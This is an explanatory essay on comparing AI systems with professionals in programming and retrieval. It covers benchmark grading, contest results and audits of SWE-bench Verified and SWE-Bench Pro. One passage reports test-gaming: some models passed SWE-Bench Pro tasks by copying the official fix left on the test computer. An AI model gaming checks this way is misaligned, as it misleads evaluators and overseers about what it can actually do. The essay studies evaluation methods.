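# Do AI Systems Outperform Professionals in Programming and Information Retrieval, and How Should the Comparison Be Made?

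## What it means to say that an AI system outperforms a professional

AI systems have begun to do two kinds of paid work, programming and information retrieval. Programming includes writing software, finding its faults and changing it as needs change. Information retrieval means finding the documents or facts that answer a question, which librarians, patent searchers and people who compile medical reviews do for a living. Both are done on a computer and mostly in text, so researchers can give a person and an AI system the same task and compare the results. The AI system does better in some of these comparisons and the person does better in others. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it arises because researchers use "outperforms" to mean different things.

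A professional is someone who does the tested kind of work for pay. Some published comparisons use students, contest champions or crowd workers (people who do small online jobs for small fees) as the human side, but these are different populations from professionals.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

Nearly all the AI systems in these comparisons are built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce text, including code. On its own, a model only takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a code editor, a search engine or a terminal (the window where programmers type commands). To fix a bug, an agent might open a file, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again.

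The word "agent" has no accepted definition, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) links to poor reproducibility in research. The glossaries of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* both require an agent to work with little to no human oversight. By that standard, a coding tool that stops for a programmer's approval after every step is hardly an agent, and a test with no person present is poor evidence about such a tool.

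A scaffold, which some companies call a harness, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) includes prompts and control logic in this definition. An agent's score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI developer Anthropic, explains. The scaffold can make a sizeable difference. In *GDPval*, a test that OpenAI built from the work of experienced professionals, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, without changing the model, by prompting it to check its documents before handing them over.

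In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system with its tools. They concede that this has an awkward consequence, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. This is less awkward in a comparison with professionals, since a working programmer also has a computer, an editor and a search engine. But a claim about "a model" is then a claim about that model in one particular scaffold.

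A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. The grader is whatever decides whether an answer is right. For code, it is usually a set of automated tests that run the program and check its behavior. For a question with one short answer, the grader may compare the reply with a reference answer. Longer work, such as a research report, usually needs another language model or a human reviewer to grade it. The pass rate is the share of tasks that the grader counts as solved, so a system that solves 40 of 50 tasks has a pass rate of 80%.

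All these graders make mistakes. Automated tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid answer that differs from the expected pattern. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work in the terminal, in which a task may ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check one particular location. This kind of error is a false rejection, while passing a wrong answer is a false acceptance. Human graders are also inconsistent. In GDPval, expert graders agreed with one another on which piece of work was better only 71% of the time.

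A pass rate also depends on how many attempts the system gets and how many must succeed, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. Suppose a system succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. If it gets three independent attempts and needs only one success, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three attempts must succeed, the chance is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends requiring only one success for tools where one is enough, and requiring every attempt to succeed for products whose users expect the same behaviour every time.

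### Precision and recall

A search that returns many documents needs two scores in place of a pass rate. Precision is the share of the retrieved items that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that the search retrieved:

precision = relevant items retrieved ÷ all items retrieved

recall = relevant items retrieved ÷ all relevant items in the collection

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 papers, of which 20 concern the side effects of a certain drug. One searcher returns 25 papers, 15 of them relevant, so precision is 15/25, or 60%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. Another returns only 8 papers, all relevant, so precision is 100% and recall is 40%. A reader who wants one sound paper on the drug will prefer the list of 8, but someone who has to decide whether the drug is safe will prefer the list of 25 and discard its 10 irrelevant papers, because the shorter list misses 12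 of the 20 relevant ones.

Either precision or recall is easy to inflate on its own. Returning the entire collection gives perfect recall at a precision of 2%. Recall is also harder to measure than precision, because it requires knowing how many relevant papers exist.

### Better than whom, and at what

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how benchmark reports often use "superhuman" to mean only that a system is more accurate than the average human. Google DeepMind presented a stricter scale in 2023. In the version set out in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. Only a system that outperforms every human is "superhuman".

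A percentile depends on whose scores it is calculated from. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits their aim of measuring general cognitive ability. But most adults cannot program, so a system could beat nearly the whole sample at programming and still be worse than an ordinary paid programmer. Claims about the very best person are also hard to support, because the uncertainty around the top score in a sample is difficult to quantify. Contests, such as those on the Japanese programming site AtCoder, at least make clear whom the system is compared with. Much professional work is done by teams, whose members check one another's work and pass the hardest problems to whoever is best at them, so a system that beats any one member may not beat the team.

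Claims also differ in how much work they cover, from a single task to a whole occupation. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, but only 30 for each of its 44 occupations. It leaves out work that needs extensive unwritten know-how, proprietary software or communication between people. Its prompts supply the full context of each task, though Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real life people often have to work out what the task is.

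The comparison also depends on whether the AI system works alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, distinguish whether an AI system can do a task instead of a person from how much more a person achieves with its help. The answers can differ. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, across many kinds of task and participant. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the experiments that also tested the AI system alone, which supplied 171 of those effects, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI system alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

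That is an average over very different experiments, and there are exceptions. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI together appraised medical and scientific evidence more accurately than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, although their analysis cannot establish that the division was the cause.

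Quality, speed and cost are also separate results. A system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that needs six hours, even if the two repairs are identical. Patwardhan and colleagues measured quality by showing experts unlabelled work from AI systems and from professionals, and analysed time and cost separately. The experts rated 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models they tested in 2025, as better than or as good as the professional's. This figure includes ties, so the share of outright wins was lower.

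### Ten tasks and several verdicts

An imaginary example shows how much these meanings can differ. The working week of a programmer who also does research for colleagues consists of ten tasks. The scores are for quality, out of 10, and the employer requires rework on anything below 7. The last column gives the hours a typical professional spends on each task in a 40-hour week.

| Task | AI system | Typical professional | Best professional | Hours |
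|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Write a function to a full specification | 10 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Fix a bug that a test already exposes | 10 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Write tests for existing code | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Translate a program into another language | 10 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Find one obscure fact on the web | 9 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Summarise a technical manual | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Find every earlier report of a fault | 6 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
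| Work out what a client needs | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Redesign part of a large old program | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Review a colleague's changes | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

The AI system averages 7.7, compared with 7.5 for the typical professional and 9.1 for the best one. Its lead over the typical professional looks larger when we count tasks, since it wins six and loses four. Against the best professional, it wins three tasks, ties three and loses four. It would be accurate to say either that the system matches or beats the best professional on 60% of tasks or that the best professional wins more tasks than the system does. Against a team of ten specialists, each of whom scores 10 on a different task, the system ties on three tasks and loses on seven.

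Applying the employer's threshold reverses the result against the typical professional, because all ten of the professional's pieces of work are acceptable and only six of the system's are. Some real tests use a similar threshold. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI systems on their own organisation's work in *We tried to automate Epoch*, and counted output that met 65% of the requirements as a failed task. Weighting by hours also reverses the result in the example. Multiplying each score by the hours for that task and dividing the total by 40 gives the system an average of 6.05 and the typical professional 7.5, because the four tasks the system does badly fill 30 hours of the week.

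If the typical professional hands the first six tasks to the system and does the other four, average quality rises to 8.7, which is higher than either achieves alone but still below the best professional's average. If checking a task takes a quarter of the time needed to do it, the six checks take 2.5 hours and the professional's working week falls from 40 hours to 32.5.

All this assumes that the professional knows beforehand which tasks to hand over. Otherwise the system tries all ten, and the professional spends 10 hours checking the results and 30 hours redoing the four bad ones. The work is better than before, but it still takes 40 hours, even if the system needed only minutes for each draft.

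### The choices behind every comparison

Anyone who compares AI systems with professionals has to settle six matters, and each can mislead.

- Which tasks to set. A benchmark full of neatly specified tasks, like the first six in the table, favours a system that does well once somebody else has worked out what to ask for.
- How to grade the answers. Tests that examine only part of a program's behaviour let faulty code through, and tests that expect one particular form of answer fail good code.
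- How to keep the answers from leaking. A model may have met the test's questions in its training data (contamination), or an agent may find the published answers on the web during the test (search-time leakage), and the score then overstates what the system could do with fresh work. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture, adds that a model can also piece an answer together from similar questions in its training data.
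- Which people to test. A weak human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on the same tasks, makes any machine look strong. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 such baselines and judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people and AI reliably.
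- How much time and money to allow. A programmer with one hour and no search engine is a much easier rival than the same programmer with a day and the usual tools, and a system's score can rise with every extra attempt that the rules permit.
- How far to carry the result. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and a clear gap between two systems on the benchmark itself can become statistically uncertain for that wider population. A job is a longer step still, since it includes tasks that resemble nothing in the benchmark.

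## Programming contests against the best human competitors

The organisers of a programming contest settle most of these choices before anyone competes. They write new problems and keep them secret until the contest starts, so no person or AI system can have seen the answers. Everyone gets the same problems and the same amount of time. A server then runs each program on hidden test inputs and scores the output, regardless of who wrote it. This makes a live contest the cleanest comparison between AI systems and people at programming, but the people in it are champions and gifted students, who don't represent paid programmers well.

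Most contests set algorithmic problems, in which a program has to compute an exact answer within a time limit. A problem might give the positions of 200,000 points and allow two seconds to find the two closest together. Checking every pair would take about 20 billion comparisons, which is too slow, so the contestant must find a method that skips most of them. Heuristic problems, such as planning routes for a fleet of delivery vans, have so many possible answers that nobody can find the best one in the time available. The program earns a score for the quality of its answer, and contestants spend hours trying to raise it.

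*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the two leading student contests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils, sets three problems on each of two five-hour days. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, with partial credit for programs that handle only the easier cases, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a program earns credit only if it passes every hidden test. Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, then by time, with 20 minutes added for each failed attempt at a problem they eventually solve.

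### Contest ratings

The website Codeforces holds contests all year round and gives its competitors ratings, which work much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If competitor A has the rating R_A and competitor B has R_B, A's expected score against B is

E_A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In chess, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. On Codeforces, a competitor's expected score against an opponent is the probability of finishing above that opponent in a contest. Two competitors with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5.

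OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an estimated rating of 2,724 for the company's model o3 and 2,214 for o1-ioi, an earlier system. The expected score for o3 against o1-ioi is 1/(1 + 10^((2,214 − 2,724)/400)), or about 0.95, so o3 should finish ahead in about 19 contests out of 20.

OpenAI's researchers estimated both systems' ratings from past contests rather than live ones. They ran the models on problems from contests held after the training data ended, worked out where each model would have placed among the human contestants, and looked for the rating that best fitted those places. The models got ten attempts at each problem against the full set of tests, whereas human contestants see only the results of preliminary tests until the contest is over. Codeforces also rewards speed, which favours a model because it can work on every problem at once.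 The researchers reduced that advantage by giving o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts.

### From AlphaCode to the olympiads

AlphaCode, which DeepMind presented in 2022, wrote up to a million candidate programs for a problem and submitted ten of them. Its successor, AlphaCode 2, solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces. These results are now out of date, as are the ratings that OpenAI published in February 2025. In those ratings, GPT-4o, which answered without first reasoning at length, scored 808, in the 11th percentile. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 to reason before answering, and they reached the 89th and 99.8th percentiles. That put o3 among the 200 best active competitors, but the very best people were still well ahead, solving more than 85% of the problems.

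OpenAI also entered o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI, under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each problem and selected 50 to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600, which placed it in the 49th percentile. Picking 50 at random would have scored 156 on average. When the researchers lifted the submission limit and submitted all 10,000, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The system had therefore generated programs good enough for a gold medal but often failed to select them.

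A year later, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants at the IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, which would have won the contest. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model needed nine submissions to solve the last, which no human team solved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think started ten minutes after the human teams and solved 10 problems, enough for a gold medal. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed with an OpenAI researcher that OpenAI's models could run code during the contest but had no internet access.

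In August 2026, an AI system beat the top human score at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Ficek and colleagues, who work with the chip company NVIDIA's Nemotron models, ran their system, Ultra-CC, during the contest, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4. The best of nearly 400 pupils, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Ultra-CC had the same hours and submission limit as the pupils and no internet access, but the IOI did not supervise the run, and the system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors. Ficek and colleagues say the comparison was made under equal time limits but not with equal resources.

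After the contest, they ran Ultra-CC five more times with their standard method, which they had not adapted for the event. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the lowest would have lost to Xu. The live result came from a single run with a margin of 37 points, so it could have gone the other way.

### The AtCoder World Tour Finals

The AtCoder World Tour Finals have a stronger field than the student contests. AtCoder invites 12 people to an algorithm division and 12 to a heuristic division, based on their results over the previous year. OpenAI sponsored the finals in 2025 and 2026 and also entered its own AI in what AtCoder billed as an exhibition match between humans and AI.

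The 2025 heuristic final, held in Tokyo on July 16, gave contestants ten hours to work on a single problem, "Group Commands and Wall Planning". Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), contestants could resubmit every five minutes and could see a provisional ranking during the contest. AtCoder then decided the final ranking on new inputs, so no one could win by tuning a program to the inputs used for the provisional scores.

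At the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, OpenAI's model worked without human help for all ten hours. It led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, overtook it near the end. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as about 1.812 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.655 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%. The other 11 finalists finished behind the model. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that OpenAI did not reveal which model it had used. OpenAI had no entrant in the algorithm division that year because its models were not good enough, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

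ALE-Agent, an AI system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests before the next finals. It beat 804 people in the four-hour contest with an algorithm that did better than the one the problem setters had in mind. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that an earlier version came 21st in a field of about 1,000 in May 2025.

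For the 2026 finals, AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen, the Humanity Prevails Award, to anyone who could beat the AI and finish first. The heuristic final now ran over two days, with submissions closed from 22:00 to 08:00 (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, 2026). The organisers chose a problem they thought would suit people, but OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was a guess.

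The algorithm final came the next day and lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems, A to E, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved A, B and C quickly. After two hours, it had made several failed attempts at D and E, while no human finalist had solved more than one problem. The system solved D after about three hours and E later, earning the full 8,300 points.

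The best human score was 4,300. No human finalist solved C or E, so those points must have come from A, B and D. The 12 finalists would therefore have had only 4,300 points even if they had pooled their solutions. They might have done better by working together from the start, but the contest did not test that.

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream that the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small scaffold that let the model use more computing power during the contest. The system had no internet access. Minaiev said that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen, and that OpenAI could not have solved most of the five problems six months earlier. The Decoder does not report how much computing power the system used, so the cost of the win cannot be estimated from its account.

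OpenAI sponsored the contest, competed in it and was the main source of information about its own system, so its description of that system calls for caution. The scores are more trustworthy because AtCoder set the problems and ran the grader. At the award ceremony, the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division.

### What a contest win implies about paid work

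These results deserve to be taken seriously partly because the opponents were so strong. The field in the algorithm final included the Belarusian contestant tourist, whom AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English* (2026) lists first among the qualifiers, with a rating of 3,797. A typical professional would do much worse than these finalists on the same problems, so a system that beats all 12 of them can safely be assumed to beat ordinary programmers at solving new algorithmic problems under time pressure.

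The heuristic division adds to the evidence because its problems are more like some kinds of paid work. Businesses also have to find good schedules and routes without knowing the best possible one, and a series of AtCoder heuristic contests is named after Asprova, a company that makes production-scheduling software. The organisers also tried to choose a 2026 problem that would put the AI at a disadvantage.

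But contests still test only a small part of a programmer's job. A contest problem comes with a complete statement of what the program must do, which inputs it will receive and how fast it must run. The contestant starts from an empty file, and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards. Dębiak has described AtCoder's algorithm finals as heavy on thinking and fairly easy to implement. In much paid programming, the idea may be simple but implementing it is hard, because the programmer has to find out what a customer meant by a vague request, locate the right place in a large, old codebase and make the change without breaking something a colleague depends on. Of the tasks in the previous section's imaginary working week, a contest problem most resembles writing a function to a full specification, which took 2 of the 40 hours.

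An employer can reasonably guess that a person who wins programming contests can also read an unclear email and ask the right question about it. An AI system may have one ability without the other, so its contest score is weaker evidence about the rest of the job than the same score from a person.

AI systems can also be expected to do unusually well at contests because contest problems are verifiable tasks, meaning that a computer can easily check the results automatically. This suits reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones, because the contest's own tests can supply the reward. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a program is easy to maintain or does what the client had in mind. AI systems could therefore improve much faster at contest problems than at the rest of a programmer's work.

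OpenAI's 2025 report gives some early evidence on how far gains in contests carry over to practical tasks. From o1-preview to o1, the estimated Codeforces rating rose from 1,258 to 1,673, or from the 62nd percentile to the 89th. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 tasks that imitate project work, the pass rate rose by only about 3%, to 63.9%. From o1 to o3, performance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from faults in existing software projects, improved by a much larger 22.8%. Contest and practical skills improved together in these models, but a large gain in one could come with a small gain in the other. All of these models are now old, and the report compares them with people only on the contest problems.

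How developers prepared a system also affects what its win implies about programming ability beyond contests. Ficek and colleagues used a collection of 22,000 competition problems to train their models, and they warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming. OpenAI says it did not train its 2025 entrants specifically for each contest, and its ICPC entry relied mainly on GPT-5, a general model. A win by a general model is better evidence about programming as a whole, but it is still indirect.

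Contest rules also take away tools that working programmers have. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) bans generative AI in the site's regular algorithm contests, except for translating problem statements, and restricts web searches. For long heuristic contests, AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) forbids people from using AI to generate many programs automatically and then choosing among them by score. Ultra-CC did something very similar at the IOI, generating up to 1,800 candidates per problem and submitting at most 50. These bans make sense in a competition between people, but they mean that a contest compares an AI system with a person who has no AI, while many professionals now use it every day.

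AtCoder may soon provide results for people working with generative AI. In August 2026 it banned conversational AI from its short heuristic contests, although simple code completion is still allowed. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) announces plans for two divisions in the long contests, one for people working without generative AI and one for people who use it.

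## Tasks from real software projects and how they are graded

A contest problem starts from an empty file, but most paid programming involves changing an existing program. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests AI systems on this kind of work. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, such as Django, which programmers use to build websites, and scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. Open-source code is public, and anyone can suggest improvements to it, usually on the website GitHub.

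Users report a fault in such a project by posting a description of it, called an issue, on GitHub. A programmer can submit a fix as a pull request, a code change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the official version. Each SWE-bench task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it.

### One task from issue to verdict

The task django-11099 is small enough to follow from start to finish. The issue reports that Django accepts usernames that end in a line break, an invisible character that nobody should have in a username. Django checks each name against a pattern, and the faulty line was:

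```python
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

The square brackets list the permitted characters, and the dollar sign stands for the end of the name. In Python, however, the dollar sign also matches just before a final line break, so "alice" followed by a line break passes the check. The project's repair replaced the dollar sign with a symbol that matches only at the very end:

```python
regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
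```

Django had the same faulty line in two places, one that handled names in English letters and one for names in any alphabet, and the fix changed both.

An AI system that attempts this task receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the repair. It has to find the two lines, work out what is wrong with them and hand in a change. It sees neither the project's own repair nor the tests. The grader then applies the system's change to the old code and runs two sets of tests, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes:

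- Tests that fail on the old code and pass once the fault is gone. For this task, such a test could enter "alice" with a line break and check that Django refuses it.
- Regression tests, which pass both before and after the repair. One of these could enter plain "alice" and check that Django still accepts it. Without regression tests, a system could "fix" the fault by refusing every username.

The system solves the task only if every test in both sets passes, and there is no partial credit.

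The grader could go wrong in this example. A system might repair only one of the two lines, and the incomplete repair could pass if the tests try only names in plain English letters. Another system might solve the problem by leaving the pattern alone and adding a separate check for line breaks. A test that checked for the new pattern, rather than which names Django accepts, would fail this solution.

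A pass rate on SWE-bench doesn't show how a system compares with professionals, because no professionals took the test under the same conditions. The original human repairs all pass, but only because the tests come from the same pull requests. The programmers who wrote the repairs could also discuss the problem with the maintainers and revise their code after review. Another good programmer, with only the issue text and a single attempt, would probably fail some of the tasks. Nobody knows how many, so a system that passes 80% might be better or worse than that programmer.

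### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The first version of SWE-bench had many unfair tasks. Some tests checked for details that the issue never mentioned, some issues were too vague, and some tests failed because of how the test environment was set up. OpenAI gives the example of a scikit-learn issue reporting that a function ignores its "copy" setting. A programmer could reasonably make the function obey the setting or remove it, but either fix may fail tests written for the other.

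In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the usual measure of progress in AI programming. By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits of the models or flaws in the tasks.

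Researchers selected 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported. In February 2026, the researchers concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Of all 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution, 18.8% had tests that checked for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had various other flaws.

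A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, illustrates the first kind of flaw. The issue is a request to make a diagram-drawing feature use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The project's own fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`. The tests import this function by name, although it does not appear in the issue. If a system solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the tests fail with an import error before they check the diagram.

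The second kind of flaw occurs in a task from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses x = 0 when a is divisible by p. For example, with a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, 0 is a correct answer because 289 is 17 × 17, but the function didn't return it. The original pull request fixed this fault and two others, and the tests cover all three, although the task describes only this one. OpenAI's models often fixed the fault described in the task but failed the tests for the other two.

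The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, so it amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. The other 362 tasks probably have fewer tests that reject correct solutions, since o3 solved them reliably. But they could easily have more tests that accept incorrect solutions, because a task with lenient tests looks easy and would not have entered the audit.

If no system could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by project details it had memorised in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the research group Epoch AI now labels its page for the benchmark "Flawed".

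### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from a wider set of projects. It uses the same grading method, with new tests for the requested change and existing tests for everything else. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each of these by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. The first method found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).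 OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

The audit again found overly strict tests and missing requirements, and also descriptions that pointed the system towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents considered it the main problem in 4.1%. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

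These counts give reason to doubt the 80.3% score. If the engineers were right about the 249 broken tasks, 482 sound ones remain, and a system that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 65.9%. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, so at least 105 of them were broken, or at least 56 by the agents' lower count. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. To pass the rest, the system must have guessed an unstated requirement, known it already or found it somewhere.

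OpenAI had a commercial reason to criticise this benchmark. The 80.3% score matches the one The Decoder gives for Claude Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that scored well above OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But another company had already reached a conclusion similar to OpenAI's.

### Correcting a score for grading errors

Datacurve, a startup with a rival benchmark, published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. It drew 30 tasks at random and had ten AI configurations attempt each task three times, for a total of 900 trials. Datacurve then used a language model to judge whether each solution worked and compared these judgments with the benchmark's test results. According to VentureBeat, the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

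"24% of the time" could mean 24% of all trials or 24% of the correct solutions, and the difference matters for any correction. It must mean all trials, because VentureBeat also reports that about 32% of all verdicts were wrong. If 8.5% were a share of the wrong solutions and 24% a share of the correct ones, the total error rate would be an average of the two and could not exceed 24%. As shares of all trials, they add up to 32.5%. Datacurve rounds the figures slightly differently on its website, to 8% and 25%, which also add up to about a third.

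The correction is then simple. The observed pass rate includes the wrong solutions that the tests accepted, so these have to come off. It leaves out the correct solutions that the tests rejected, so these have to go back on:

true rate = observed rate − false acceptances + false rejections

Suppose the tests had passed 500 out of 1,000 trials. With Datacurve's error rates, the full results would be:

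| | Tests pass it | Tests fail it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solution is correct | 415 | 240 | 655 |
| Solution is wrong | 85 | 260 | 345 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The true rate is 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5%, so the tests understated the systems' ability by 15.5 percentage points.

Adding 15.5 points to every score on SWE-Bench Pro would be a mistake, though, because the error rates are for all ten configurations that Datacurve tested, combined. A system that passes 80.3% of its trials fails only 19.7%, so the tests cannot have wrongly failed it in 24% of them. Each system needs its own error rates because strong and weak systems make different mistakes.

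The rates are also uncertain because the judge was a language model, which can be wrong too. Each task accounts for 30 of the 900 trials, so one bad set of tests could produce many of the errors. Datacurve benefits if people lose faith in SWE-Bench Pro, but it has published its tasks and the full records of the agents' attempts, so others can check its work. The agreement with OpenAI's audit supports the general finding that the tests are wrong too often for a gap of a few points between two systems to mean much.

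The audit also found that some systems passed by copying the official fix, which SWE-Bench Pro had left on the test computer as part of each project's full history. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied the fix in more than 12% of their reviewed trials, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

### What maintainers would accept

Even a perfect set of tests would show only that a change works. Maintainers also want code that is readable, follows the project's conventions and won't cause trouble later. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would merge changes that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests.

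METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, much as they would in their normal work. The pull requests addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and the agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each pull request, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or ask for changes, and gave their main reason.

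The maintainers also reviewed 47 pull requests written by people, without being told which ones they were. All 47 were the original fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, or standards have changed since. Most of the rejected human work was close, though, as the maintainers rated about 85% of all the human pull requests as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable.

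METR adjusted the AI results by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the 68%. A model whose work maintainers accepted on 34% of the tasks would have an adjusted score of 50%. The automated scores needed no adjustment, because all the human repairs pass the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI pull requests that pass the tests, even after allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency.

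The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so it is impossible to tell how much of this variation comes from the projects and how much from the reviewers.

Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the fault or broke other code, although they had passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more changes accepted than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejections were for code quality alone. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models of the time.

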